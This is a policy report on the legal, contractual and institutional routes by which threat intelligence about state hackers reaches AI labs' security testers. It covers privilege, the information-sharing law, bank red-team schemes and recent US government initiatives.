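After a serious break-in, American companies often have their outside lawyers hire the investigators. The victim expects lawsuits, and US courts let it withhold confidential legal advice and documents it prepared because of expected litigation. People often call both protections "privilege".

Capital One claimed the second protection after a hacker, who wasn't working for a state, took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for incident response. After the breach, its law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, now under the lawyers' direction. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing it, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The bank hadn't shown that the report would have been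 any different without the lawsuits. It had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

The ruling gives lawyers a reason to keep such reports away from everyday security work, which is where testers would use them. After a break-in, a lab may therefore refuse to show the investigators' report even to its own testers. The lab can get around this by commissioning a second, purely factual report for its security staff. Privilege protects advice and documents, not the underlying facts, so an investigator who learned a technique on a privileged case may still be free to use it elsewhere, unless the contract with the law firm forbids it.

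### What a subscription allows

Testers can also read the reports that firms sell, but their rights depend on who paid. If the lab subscribes, CrowdStrike's terms let an outside contractor use the product only on the lab's behalf, for the lab's internal use and under a duty of confidentiality. The contractor can't be a CrowdStrike competitor. This could exclude some of the best-qualified testers, because many testing companies sell threat intelligence or detection software.

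A testing company that subscribes to the reports itself would probably need a licence that covers client work. An older set of CrowdStrike terms defined internal use as serving the subscriber's own needs rather than its customers', and planning a lab's test from the reports looks a lot like serving a customer.

Some licences allow short extracts. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Falcon Intelligence Clause in Contracts* lets subscribers quote or paraphrase up to 1,500 characters from any one CrowdStrike report for a limited outside audience, with attribution. That is roughly 250 words, enough to describe one technique but hardly enough for a three-week intrusion. Copyright alone wouldn't stop a tester from restating the facts in new words, but this contract limits paraphrase too.

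### Coloured labels

Security teams mark much of the information they exchange with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The current version dates from 2022.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What this means for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals in the exchange | A tester who was present can't put it in a report to the lab |
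| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A lab can brief its own testers but not an outside company |
| Amber | The same, plus the organisation's clients | A testing company can pass it to the lab |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Testers in that community can use it |
| Clear | Anyone | No limit |

A testing company may pass information marked amber to a lab, because the lab is its client. On a literal reading, a lab that receives such information may not pass it to the testing company, which is its supplier, but it can ask the sender for permission.

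The labels are conventions, and ignoring one is not in itself illegal. But a contract can make them binding, and a recipient who ignores them will probably stop receiving anything useful. The 2015 sharing law may also give them some legal force, because it requires recipients to follow otherwise lawful restrictions that the sharer imposes, and an amber label could plausibly count as one.

### Privacy, competition and export rules

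American communications-privacy law mainly restricts the sharing of messages. With some exceptions, the Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer email to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages without consent. Microsoft could explain to a tester how Storm-0558 forged its login tokens, but it generally couldn't hand over the emails the hackers read.

European data protection law makes it harder to share raw logs, especially when a European victim's logs go to a tester in the United States. Names and email addresses are personal data, and IP addresses often are too. The law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data, but only as far as necessary, and a test plan rarely needs to identify the owner of a laptop the hackers used.

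Lawyers worry that rivals who meet regularly could break competition law. If the big AI labs met every month to compare attacks, they could also compare prices or agree to boycott a supplier. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. A security firm that describes a technique to one tester runs little risk of breaking competition law.

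Export controls matter most for working tools. US rules cover software made to create, deliver or control intrusion malware, and some of the technology for developing it. Giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. Much defensive work is exempt, and the rules don't cover published information. A firm can discuss public techniques freely, but should check the rules before sending a command-and-control program to a tester abroad.

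### What the 2015 sharing law covers

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets any non-federal body share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with any other, or with the federal government. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it can override American privacy statutes, but not European ones. Companies, individuals and state governments count as non-federal bodies, but foreign powers don't. The law therefore covers sharing indicators with a private British testing company, but not with GCHQ.

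Security analysts normally use "indicator" for a trace such as a domain. The legal term is much wider. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), it means information necessary to describe or identify:

- malicious probing of a system for weaknesses;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability;
- a vulnerability itself;
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
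- malicious command and control;
- the harm done, including a description of what the attackers took;
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids disclosing it.

Congress has since moved the definition to another section, where it begins with the same words, according to CustomsMobile's copy. Techniques clearly qualify, which helps testers. A description of the stolen turbine drawings would qualify, but the drawings themselves wouldn't, and the victim's name would seldom be necessary.

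Before sharing, a firm must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, either by reviewing the material or by using software. It can leave in the address of a hijacked account that sent a malicious email, for example, but must remove an engineer's medical appointments found in the same mailbox.

In return, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against private bodies for sharing or receiving indicators in line with the law. Companies also get an exemption from competition law, but it doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanging customer lists. Sharing is voluntary, and receiving one indicator doesn't entitle a company to more.

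The law also leaves contracts and trade secret protections in force, which seriously limits what a firm with confidential clients can share. If the turbine maker sued its investigators for telling an AI lab too much, the firm would cite the law's protection from lawsuits, and the turbine maker would respond with the clause preserving contracts. The turbine maker seems to have the better argument, because that clause would achieve little if firms could escape any confidentiality agreement by calling the information an indicator.

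The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the secretaries of defence and homeland security to issue procedures for sharing what agencies know. The procedures must cover sharing classified indicators with outsiders who have clearances, sharing material that agencies can declassify, and warning organisations under threat. They must also protect sources and methods, so the ordinary secrecy rules still apply.

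One result is Automated Indicator Sharing, a Department of Homeland Security programme that sends indicators directly to participants' machines. Most of these indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Some are unclassified but originate in classified operations. A company can therefore receive a domain without learning that an agency found it on a hacker's workstation.

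The law doesn't specifically address AI. The theft of model weights should easily fit its definition of a threat. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, is less certain to fit, because a rival might do it through an ordinary paid account and the definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks.

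### Is planning an attack a permitted purpose?

Recipients may use shared indicators only for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. Copying the turbine thieves' technique to test whether a lab's backup system would withstand it fits this definition well, because the tester is looking for vulnerabilities so that the lab can fix them. The law lists monitoring and defensive measures as permitted uses but also allows other uses for the same purpose, so planning a test can qualify even though the law doesn't mention red teams.

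A test that detects a vulnerability can count as a "defensive measure", but not if it gives unauthorised access to somebody else's system, or substantially harms it, without the owner's consent. The lab can consent for its own machines, but if its weights are on a cloud company's servers, the tester may need that company's permission as well. The protection from lawsuits covers monitoring, sharing and receiving, so a tester who accidentally wrecks a training run will have to rely on the contract with the lab.

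The firm that supplied the information can impose tighter limits. If the firm lets a lab use an indicator only to block traffic, the lab's testers can't use that indicator in an exercise.

### Four deadlines in fifteen months

Congress passed the law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended the government shutdown revived it from 12 November until 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension on 3 February, which ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

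As of 3 December, Congress had not extended the information-sharing law further. The House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension, but the Senate version doesn't (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senate leaders were preparing to combine the defence bill with another stopgap, and the text might appear that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Senator Mike Rounds expected a stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If the stopgap again includes the sharing law, firms will be protected for a few more months, until the next deadline.

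### Did the 2025 lapse slow sharing?

Sharing remained legal during the lapse, as Morrison Foerster advised clients, but companies lost the law's special protections. *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations exchange threat information, reported that companies were less willing to share with the government. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA also seemed to be sharing less in return. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance said that members were involving lawyers more often before sharing anything.

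This evidence is believable but thin. It comes from people who want the law renewed, and nobody has published figures on what companies shared before and during the lapse. The six-week lapse also coincided with the government shutdown, which could explain much of the drop in information from federal agencies. The reports about lawyers are more persuasive, because a shutdown gives companies no reason to consult lawyers before sharing with each other.

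By October 2026 Daniel hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, and he attributed a fall in CISA's alerts to cuts in staff and money. His members had agreements and habits in place long before the lapse, but an AI lab negotiating its first exchange with a testing company has neither, so the uncertainty may matter more to it.

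### Senator Paul's condition

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal unless it includes his amendment on free speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten companies such as Twitter and Facebook. Paul objects to how the agency CISA tried to influence which posts social media companies removed during the Biden administration, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed free speech.

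Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law, often called CISA 2015. Peters has a point, because the law covers the exchange of threat information and already limits what the government may do with it. Paul could reply that the renewal bill is a convenient place for an amendment he has wanted for more than two years. But his stated objection is to the agency's past conduct, and he hasn't offered evidence that sharing information under this law restricted anyone's speech. Starks reported that Trump administration officials also want the law extended unchanged.

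Roll Call reported in October that the committee may have a different chair in the new Congress, which could change the law's prospects. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored his bill for a plain renewal until 2035.

### From the turbine maker to the AI lab

Suppose the firm that investigated the turbine theft also sells security tests, and an AI lab hires it for one six months later. Real firms such as Mandiant do both kinds of work. A Mandiant retainer covers emergency investigations and simulated attacks, and the company advertises that it uses its experience of breaches to help clients prepare.

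The firm's contract with the turbine maker resembles Mandiant's, so the firm owns the indicators and general know-how, and the turbine maker's confidential information stays confidential. The lab wants a test based on the same hackers. The firm could sort its evidence like this:

| Rule | Evidence from the investigation | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| May reuse | The unusual way of stealing administrators' passwords, which the firm saw at seven victims | Repeat it on the lab's systems |
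| May use with care | The hackers' script, which names the turbine maker's servers | Write new commands that work the same way |
| May use with care | The three weeks the hackers spent inside before the theft | Give a range drawn from several victims, without industries or dates |
| May use with care | The false supplier's domain | Register a new one that imitates a supplier of the lab |
| May not use | The drawings, passwords, network diagram and the report for the turbine maker's lawyers | Never open the files |
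| May not use | A mistake in the turbine maker's firewall settings | Look for mistakes at the lab from scratch |

A client can often be identified even after the firm removes its name. Many people in the industry could recognize "a turbine maker that lost its drawings in March." If a detail comes from only one case, the firm should ask that client for permission to share it or leave it out. Details that recur at several victims are safer to share, and they make a better test because they are more likely to reflect the hackers' habits.

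The case is harder if the hackers used a previously unknown flaw in commercial backup software that the lab also runs. Finding the flaw on the turbine maker's network doesn't make it the turbine maker's secret, and the 2015 sharing law counts a vulnerability as an indicator. But the investigation contract may still forbid disclosure, and a careless test report could spread knowledge of the flaw before anybody has fixed it. The firm should get the turbine maker's consent, report the flaw to the software's maker, and agree with both on when it can tell the lab.

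The firm can withhold the case files from the testers and have one investigator who knows the contract write them a short briefing. The investigator can also join the test. Unlike a cleared tester who has read a secret report, the investigator may openly reuse a general technique from the earlier job, as long as the turbine maker's contract lets the firm keep such know-how.

The lab must decide how much of its experience the firm may reuse for later clients. A strict contract would keep details of the lab's defences private, which is reasonable. But if the contract also barred reusing what the firm learned about the hackers, testers at other labs would lack that knowledge.

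## How do testers use intelligence on state hackers, and what does a test lose without it?

An ordinary penetration test looks for flaws in a single system, such as a website. In a threat-led test, testers use intelligence about particular attackers to attack a whole organisation as those attackers would. Hardly anyone in the organisation knows about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice an attack and how they respond.

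Testers use intelligence to decide whom to imitate and what that attacker wants. A ransomware gang would lock the turbine maker's computers, while the contractor's hackers would copy the drawings and try to leave everything working. Intelligence also helps testers choose techniques, since they might otherwise just use the ones they know best. They can use it to estimate how patient and well funded the attacker would be. A hacker working for a fixed price may give up after a month, but one with a ministry's budget can wait for an administrator to make a mistake. Intelligence also affects what counts as failure. An alarm an hour after the break-in may come in time to save the company from the gang, but too late to stop spies who left with the drawings after forty minutes.

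### How British regulators test banks

Banks have the most developed version of this practice. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes CBEST, the scheme British regulators have used to test banks since 2014. The regulators can ask for a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident. The bank then sets up a small control group, the only employees who know about the test, and hires specialists that the Bank of England has accredited.

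A threat-intelligence firm spends about ten weeks on two reports, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. One describes the bank being tested as an attacker would see it, including any internal information that has leaked. The other profiles the most likely attackers and sets out fictional scenarios based on real attacks. The firm must deal with the regulators' comments on both reports before finalising them. Testers then have about 14 weeks to plan the attack, carry it out on the bank's live systems and review the results. The attackers' goals, such as control of a payment system, become "flags" for the testers to capture. The whole project takes nine to twelve months on average.

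Real attackers may prepare for months and don't have to obey the law. To make up for this, the bank gives the specialists some information about its systems, and if the testers get stuck it can let them through to the next stage. Afterwards the testers also estimate what they could have achieved with more time and resources, though they haven't demonstrated this in the test.

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a modest role. The regulators check that the bank has signed up for the NCSC's free Early Warning Service, which includes "privileged feeds" that the Bank of England describes as unavailable elsewhere. The feeds go to the bank's defenders, not to the testers. The NCSC also contributes to the regulators' periodic report on what the tests found. The commercial provider produces the threat report for each bank.

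### TIBER-EU and DORA

The Dutch central bank, DNB, introduced a similar scheme in 2016. Two years later the European Central Bank (ECB) based TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) on it. In *Tales from the Trenches*, Branderhorst, the Dutch scheme's head of threat intelligence, counted more than 40 tests after six years.

Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), an outside company must write the threat report, and outside testers normally carry out the attack. A test manager from the central bank or another authority follows the test and can refuse to recognise it if anybody cheats.

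Intelligence agencies can contribute before any individual test begins. The authorities in a country may produce a general report on threats to its financial sector, and the ECB suggests that the national intelligence agency review it "if possible". The Dutch version covers geopolitics, the most relevant advanced attackers, their motives and some sample scenarios, according to DNB's *ART Threat Intelligence Guide*. The review lets an agency use what it knows without revealing much. For example, it could recommend dropping a group that has lost interest in banks without explaining why. But a report on a whole country's financial sector is poorly suited to warning one bank about a plot against it, and both the report and the review are optional.

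The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for many financial companies. They must take one at least every three years, and the ECB is responsible for the tests of the most significant banks, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover large banks as well as certain payment companies, trading venues and insurers, though an authority can excuse a company whose importance or risk doesn't justify a test.

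The authority must approve the threat report and the attack plan. It can also stop a bank from hiring a provider that doesn't meet the requirements, including any set by national security law. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, and at most one may be speculative rather than based on known threats. After the test, the bank must submit a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

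| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat report | An accredited outside company | An outside company | An outside company |
| Who attacks | Accredited outside testers | Usually outside testers | Outside testers at least every third time, and always for the most significant banks |
| Who supervises | The financial regulators | A test manager from the responsible authority | The responsible authority, which must approve each main step |
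| Role of national security bodies | The NCSC runs a warning service and comments on overall findings | An intelligence agency may review the general threat report | National security law can rule out a provider |
| Time for the attack | About 14 weeks, with planning and review | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |

None of the three schemes requires an agency to supply secret intelligence for a particular test, so the best-established threat-led tests rely mainly on commercial and public reports and what the tested company knows about itself.

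### What the testers got away with

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks and other financial companies. The attackers testers most often imitated included highly capable state hackers, criminal groups and malicious employees. Yet most of the weaknesses the testers exploited were ordinary. Some companies hadn't installed security updates. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks.

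The tests produced 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. This number is hard to interpret, because the Bank of England doesn't say how many attempts failed or how often companies had to help the testers. The list of weaknesses is more informative, though not new. In 2024 the Bank had already concluded from earlier tests that companies needed better basic security.

More threat intelligence would not have removed the passwords stored in spreadsheets. The same companies rated their own threat-intelligence work above target in all four areas of a standard assessment. Their lowest score was for planning, and the regulators warned that some companies may be producing intelligence that doesn't match what they need.

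### One file, two test plans

Suppose a company makes an industrial coating and keeps the complete recipe in one file. It hires testers, who put a false recipe next to the real one and try to steal the false one. The testers have read public reports and a commercial report they bought. These describe state hackers, criminal gangs and bribed employees stealing secrets from similar manufacturers, and the testers plan a scenario for each type of thief.

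Before the testers start, an intelligence agency sends the company a tearline, which is an unclassified summary of a classified report. The agency reports that a foreign government has told its hackers to get the recipe. The hackers plan to log in through a contractor that maintains the company's computers, then do nothing for about six weeks.

| Part of the plan | From public and commercial reports | With the tearline |
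|---|---|---|
| Attackers | State hackers, a gang and a bribed employee, with equal time for each | Mainly the state hackers, with shorter tests of the other two |
| Way in | A deceptive email or a stolen password | The contractor's account, with the contractor's permission |
| Pace | The testers look for the file within days | They log in once and wait six weeks |
| Goal | The false recipe | The same |
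| Methods inside the network | Common ones from published reports | The same |
| Failure | The false recipe leaves the network | The same, or nobody can trace the attack back to the first login |

The six-week wait is the most useful change. Security staff may notice the contractor's odd login, find nothing else wrong and close the alert. When somebody opens the recipe six weeks later, the staff have to connect the two events, which they can't do if the company deletes its logs after 30 days. Testers working only from the public reports would probably not have thought of waiting, and few clients would have paid them to. The wait takes up half of a 12-week test, so the company has to either pay for a longer test or schedule the login before the main test begins.

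Much of the test plan stays the same because the tearline doesn't include how the hackers will find and copy the file. The testers still have to work that out from published techniques. They also keep the gang and the bribed employee in the test, because the state hackers may change their plan and other attackers want the recipe too.

The tearline is most useful to a company that would have passed the original test, because that company might otherwise have concluded that its recipe was safe. A company that fails the original test already knows from the result that its recipe is at risk, though the tearline may help it decide which weakness to fix first.

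### Do secrets add much?

The argument against needing secret intelligence is that published techniques already defeat most defences. The Dutch government's counter-terrorism and security coordinator (NCTV) takes a similar view of ordinary organisations. Its *Cybersecurity Assessment Netherlands 2025* advises them not to "fixate on the complex threat landscape" and to get the basics right. The CBEST findings are stronger evidence, because testers imitating state hackers got far with simple methods even against banks, which have more reason than most companies to defend themselves well.

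Even the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, used public cases to illustrate its comments on the 2025 findings. It described how Volt Typhoon uses real passwords and tools already on the victim's network, and recommended dividing networks into separate parts to slow such hackers. The NCSC may have thought public examples were enough, or it may have been unable to use others.

The CBEST evidence is limited, however, because testers with a deadline take the easiest way in, so they tend to find basic weaknesses wherever there are any. Their success doesn't show how they would do once the company had fixed those weaknesses. Measuring what secrets add would require two equally good teams to test the same company, one with a tearline and one without. The published bank findings contain no such comparison.

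The opposing argument is that published techniques come from attackers who were caught. The BRICKSTORM hackers went unnoticed for more than a year on average, so a technique may be old by the time testers can read about it. A company could block every technique in the public record and still be vulnerable to the best attackers.

The ECB partly accepts this. It tells testers to combine the techniques of several groups instead of repeating past attacks. It also allows one "scenario-X", in which testers may use methods that nobody has seen yet but that experts expect. This is sensible, but experts can think of many new attacks and have no way of knowing which one a foreign ministry has paid for, whereas an intelligence agency with access to the hackers' network might know.

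Agencies' secrets also cover only hackers whom somebody managed to observe. The most careful hackers presumably protect their own computers better than most, which makes them harder to observe. But hackers who don't know that an agency is watching have no reason to change their methods, so a secret report is more likely than a public one to describe what they do now.

The importance of unpublished techniques also depends on how they are spread among hacking teams. Suppose a theft takes five steps, and the company catches every published technique but no unpublished one. If hackers have a 30% chance of using an unpublished technique at each step, independently of the others, they will complete all five unnoticed about once in 400 attempts (0.3 to the fifth power). But if 30% of hacking teams have unpublished techniques for every step, 30% of attacks will succeed.

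Ordinary state hackers are probably closer to the first case, since most of them rely heavily on common methods and a good defence gets several chances to notice them. The institutions that Level 5 is meant to keep out are closer to the second. So the sceptics are probably right about most companies and most attackers, but wrong about a company that has fixed its basic weaknesses and faces the best attackers. If the reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3 are correct, testers can still teach both labs a lot with published techniques. But a lab that wants to reach Level 5 can't rely on tests that use only those techniques.

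Testers can make up for some missing intelligence. If they don't know which undiscovered flaw the hackers would use to get in, the company can give them the access that such a flaw would provide. European testers call this a "leg-up". The ECB doesn't allow a company to hand over the flag itself or switch off its defences, so the rest of the test is still meaningful. But the company doesn't learn whether it would have noticed the break-in. Without intelligence, testers also still have to guess where the hackers would start, how long they would wait and what they would do if an alarm went off.

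### What a company can conclude from a pass

The British and European authorities both reject the idea of passing or failing these tests, because they want companies to learn from the weaknesses found. At the end of a European test, the authority signs an attestation, which confirms only that the company followed the rules. A bank could receive one even if the testers captured every flag. So when an AI lab announces that it has "completed" a threat-led test, the public can't tell from this how well it did.

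Say the company passes if the testers can't take the false recipe. If the testers had only public and commercial reports, a pass is evidence that the company can stop competent people who use known methods for about three months. If they also had the tearline, a pass is also evidence that the company would probably have stopped one real plan, as it stood when the agency learned of it. Neither pass shows that a top intelligence agency would fail.

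Three scenarios are also a small sample. If attacks like these succeeded 63% of the time, all three would still fail about one time in twenty by chance (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 5%). A company that stops all three therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that most such attacks would work. A successful theft is much easier to interpret, because a single one proves that there is a way to steal the file.

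### From banks to AI labs

Most of the method would work at an AI lab. The ECB designed TIBER-EU so that countries can use it outside finance. A lab can hire one company to write the threat report and another to attack, keep the test secret from its security staff, and have the attackers and security staff review the attack together afterwards.

A lab would have to judge the results more strictly than a bank does. European tests must include threats to the availability and accuracy of a bank's systems as well as to its secrets, and a bank can often restore a service or correct a record. A lab can't recall model weights once someone has copied them, so it has failed even if its staff discover the theft the next morning, though they may deserve credit for a quick investigation.

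The supervisor is harder to replace. A bank's supervisor can demand a test, reject a weak threat report and check for months afterwards that the bank fixes what the test found. A lab that arranges its own test can leave out its most fragile systems, choose lenient testers and ignore the findings. US regulators focus on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an attack, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, so American banks offer labs less of a model to follow.

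Supervision can change behaviour even without penalties. After a separate ECB cyber test, one group of banks increased cybersecurity spending by 81% on average, and the number of critical systems that were no longer supported fell by 41%, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026). The banks faced no fines, and the ECB didn't publish their individual results. The fall in unsupported systems is the better evidence, since a bank can spend more without becoming safer.

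British regulators can also publish what they learn from a dozen or so tests without naming anybody. This would be difficult with only a handful of leading AI labs, because readers could often guess which lab had the weakness. A lab could give an outside body some of a supervisor's powers by contract, including the right to approve the scope of a test and to check the repairs. But the lab could let the contract expire after a bad result, whereas a bank can't end its regulator's supervision.

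## What intelligence reaches AI labs and their testers now?

No American regulator requires AI labs to take threat-led tests, and no law entitles a lab to intelligence for such a test. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has announced several voluntary arrangements that might provide some intelligence. Most are for sharing information about AI models or software flaws. The closest thing to an offer of intelligence about hackers is one paragraph in NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in the national security agencies.

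### What NSPM-11 promises

Most of the memorandum is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about protecting the companies that build it. The secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. (The administration calls the defence secretary the secretary of war.) These partnerships "may include":

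- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint AI red-team exercises;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which military suppliers receive.

The officials have to develop partnerships, but the partnerships don't have to include anything specific. An agency could comply just by advising a lab on the physical security of its data centre. A lab can decline to take part. If an agency promises threat intelligence and never sends any, the lab can't sue, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

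The only threat named in section 4(c) is distillation. Distillation requires only a model's answers, not a break-in, so a partnership against it could be very useful to a lab while the lab's testers learn nothing about how hackers reach the weights. Under another paragraph, the director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting intelligence on foreign AI technology. That paragraph doesn't mention the hackers who target American labs, though a classified annex due in early September may.

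The 120 days ended on 3 October. Section 4(c) doesn't require the agencies to announce their partnerships, so silence since then is poor evidence that there are none. The NSA and several labs were certainly talking in private during the summer and autumn. Outsiders can't tell whether those talks covered state hackers' methods, or in how much detail.

A lab's other dealings with the government could also affect what it learns. Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to switch off, or alter without approval, an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and threat-intelligence sharing is one of the permitted reasons. This is sensible, because foreign spies will target a lab even if it is on bad terms with the Pentagon.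 But the lab would need an agency head willing to sign the exception and report it to the White House.

### Exercises against a model or a network?

The memorandum doesn't define "AI red-team exercises", and the phrase can mean two different things. AI developers usually mean sending a model requests to see whether it will help with, for example, building a weapon or breaking into a computer. Security testers mean attacking an organisation's network, perhaps to copy the model's weights. A lab can do well on one test and badly on the other. Its model may refuse every dangerous request while the password protecting the weights is kept in a spreadsheet, and a thief who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

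The context suggests that network tests are at least allowed, because the partnerships are supposed to secure the technology, and the memorandum's definition of that technology includes servers, cloud services and networking. But an exercise in which officials try to distil a model through its public interface would fit the context equally well. An agency that already tests models may find that kind of exercise easier than testing networks.

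VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA tests unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, which is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The article doesn't name its sources for this, and it doesn't describe any test of a lab's own defences.

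At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei adds that the labs secure and police themselves.

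The measures in the article are the pause, a public warning earlier than even the companies had expected, and guidelines for moving to stronger encryption. These are reasonable responses to a dangerous discovery, but none of them shows whether the turbine contractor's hackers could steal it. The NSA may have helped the labs with that too, though the article doesn't mention it.

A tester without a clearance can learn from this episode that state hackers may now want a lab's mathematical notes as much as its weights. Notes are much smaller than weights, so hackers could copy them in seconds, and researchers may well keep them on ordinary laptops. A test that checks only for huge files leaving the network would miss that theft. The lab could plant a false research file as a second flag for the testers to capture.

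### The NSA's renamed centre

Section 4(c) directs the NSA's director to work through the agency's AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. It is part of a larger NSA centre, formerly run by Morgan Adamski, that works with companies.

The stated goal of the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* is to defend the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies. The agency's definition of AI security includes protecting models and training data from theft, so the centre's subject clearly includes model weights.

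The mission statement is narrower, referring to AI in national security systems and among the companies that supply the military. A lab that sells a model to the Pentagon would presumably qualify, at least for that model. The centre's mission less obviously extends to the lab's next model, which may not be in any government system yet but which a foreign government would probably want more. Section 4(c) helps because it covers "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" whether or not the government uses them.

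This is the most promising existing body for testers because it belongs to an agency that breaks into foreign systems. Even a short unclassified conversation with its staff about a test plan could help testers more than another feed of domains.

### A sharing centre that is still a plan

Health-ISAC is one of many information sharing and analysis centres, through which companies in the same industry exchange warnings. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for an AI-ISAC to share information and intelligence about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's testing centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director were to set it up.

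In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The center doesn't appear to have opened since. The plan contained 103 recommendations, by the count in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), so slow progress on some is unsurprising, but labs and their testers have now gone well over a year without the center.

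IT-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for the information technology industry, welcomes the plan's interest in sharing. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that the government should give the job to existing centres. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this answer, but it may be right, since members of an established centre already trust each other enough to share, and that trust takes time to build. The case for a new body is that the theft of weights concerns only a few companies, and their warnings could get lost among those of a whole industry.

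Since January 2025, CISA has offered AI companies a playbook for reporting incidents voluntarily. CISA asks for reports of, among other things, malicious activity against AI systems and suspicious behaviour, and uses the Traffic Light Protocol to control who sees them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. The playbook also points companies to ISACs and the NSA's centre. A tester would benefit only if CISA or another participant turned these reports into warnings with enough detail to re-enact the attacks.

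A change in legal status might open more channels for intelligence to reach AI labs. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a report that recommends adding AI to the sixteen official sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and tools, and might make clearances easier to obtain.

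### Flaws, models and voluntary warnings

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the newest AI models can find in large numbers. In July the administration set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks and hospitals, can share what they have found and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Trump told the NSA and other agencies to arrange it. Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, said that the group included developers of open-source models but didn't say which.

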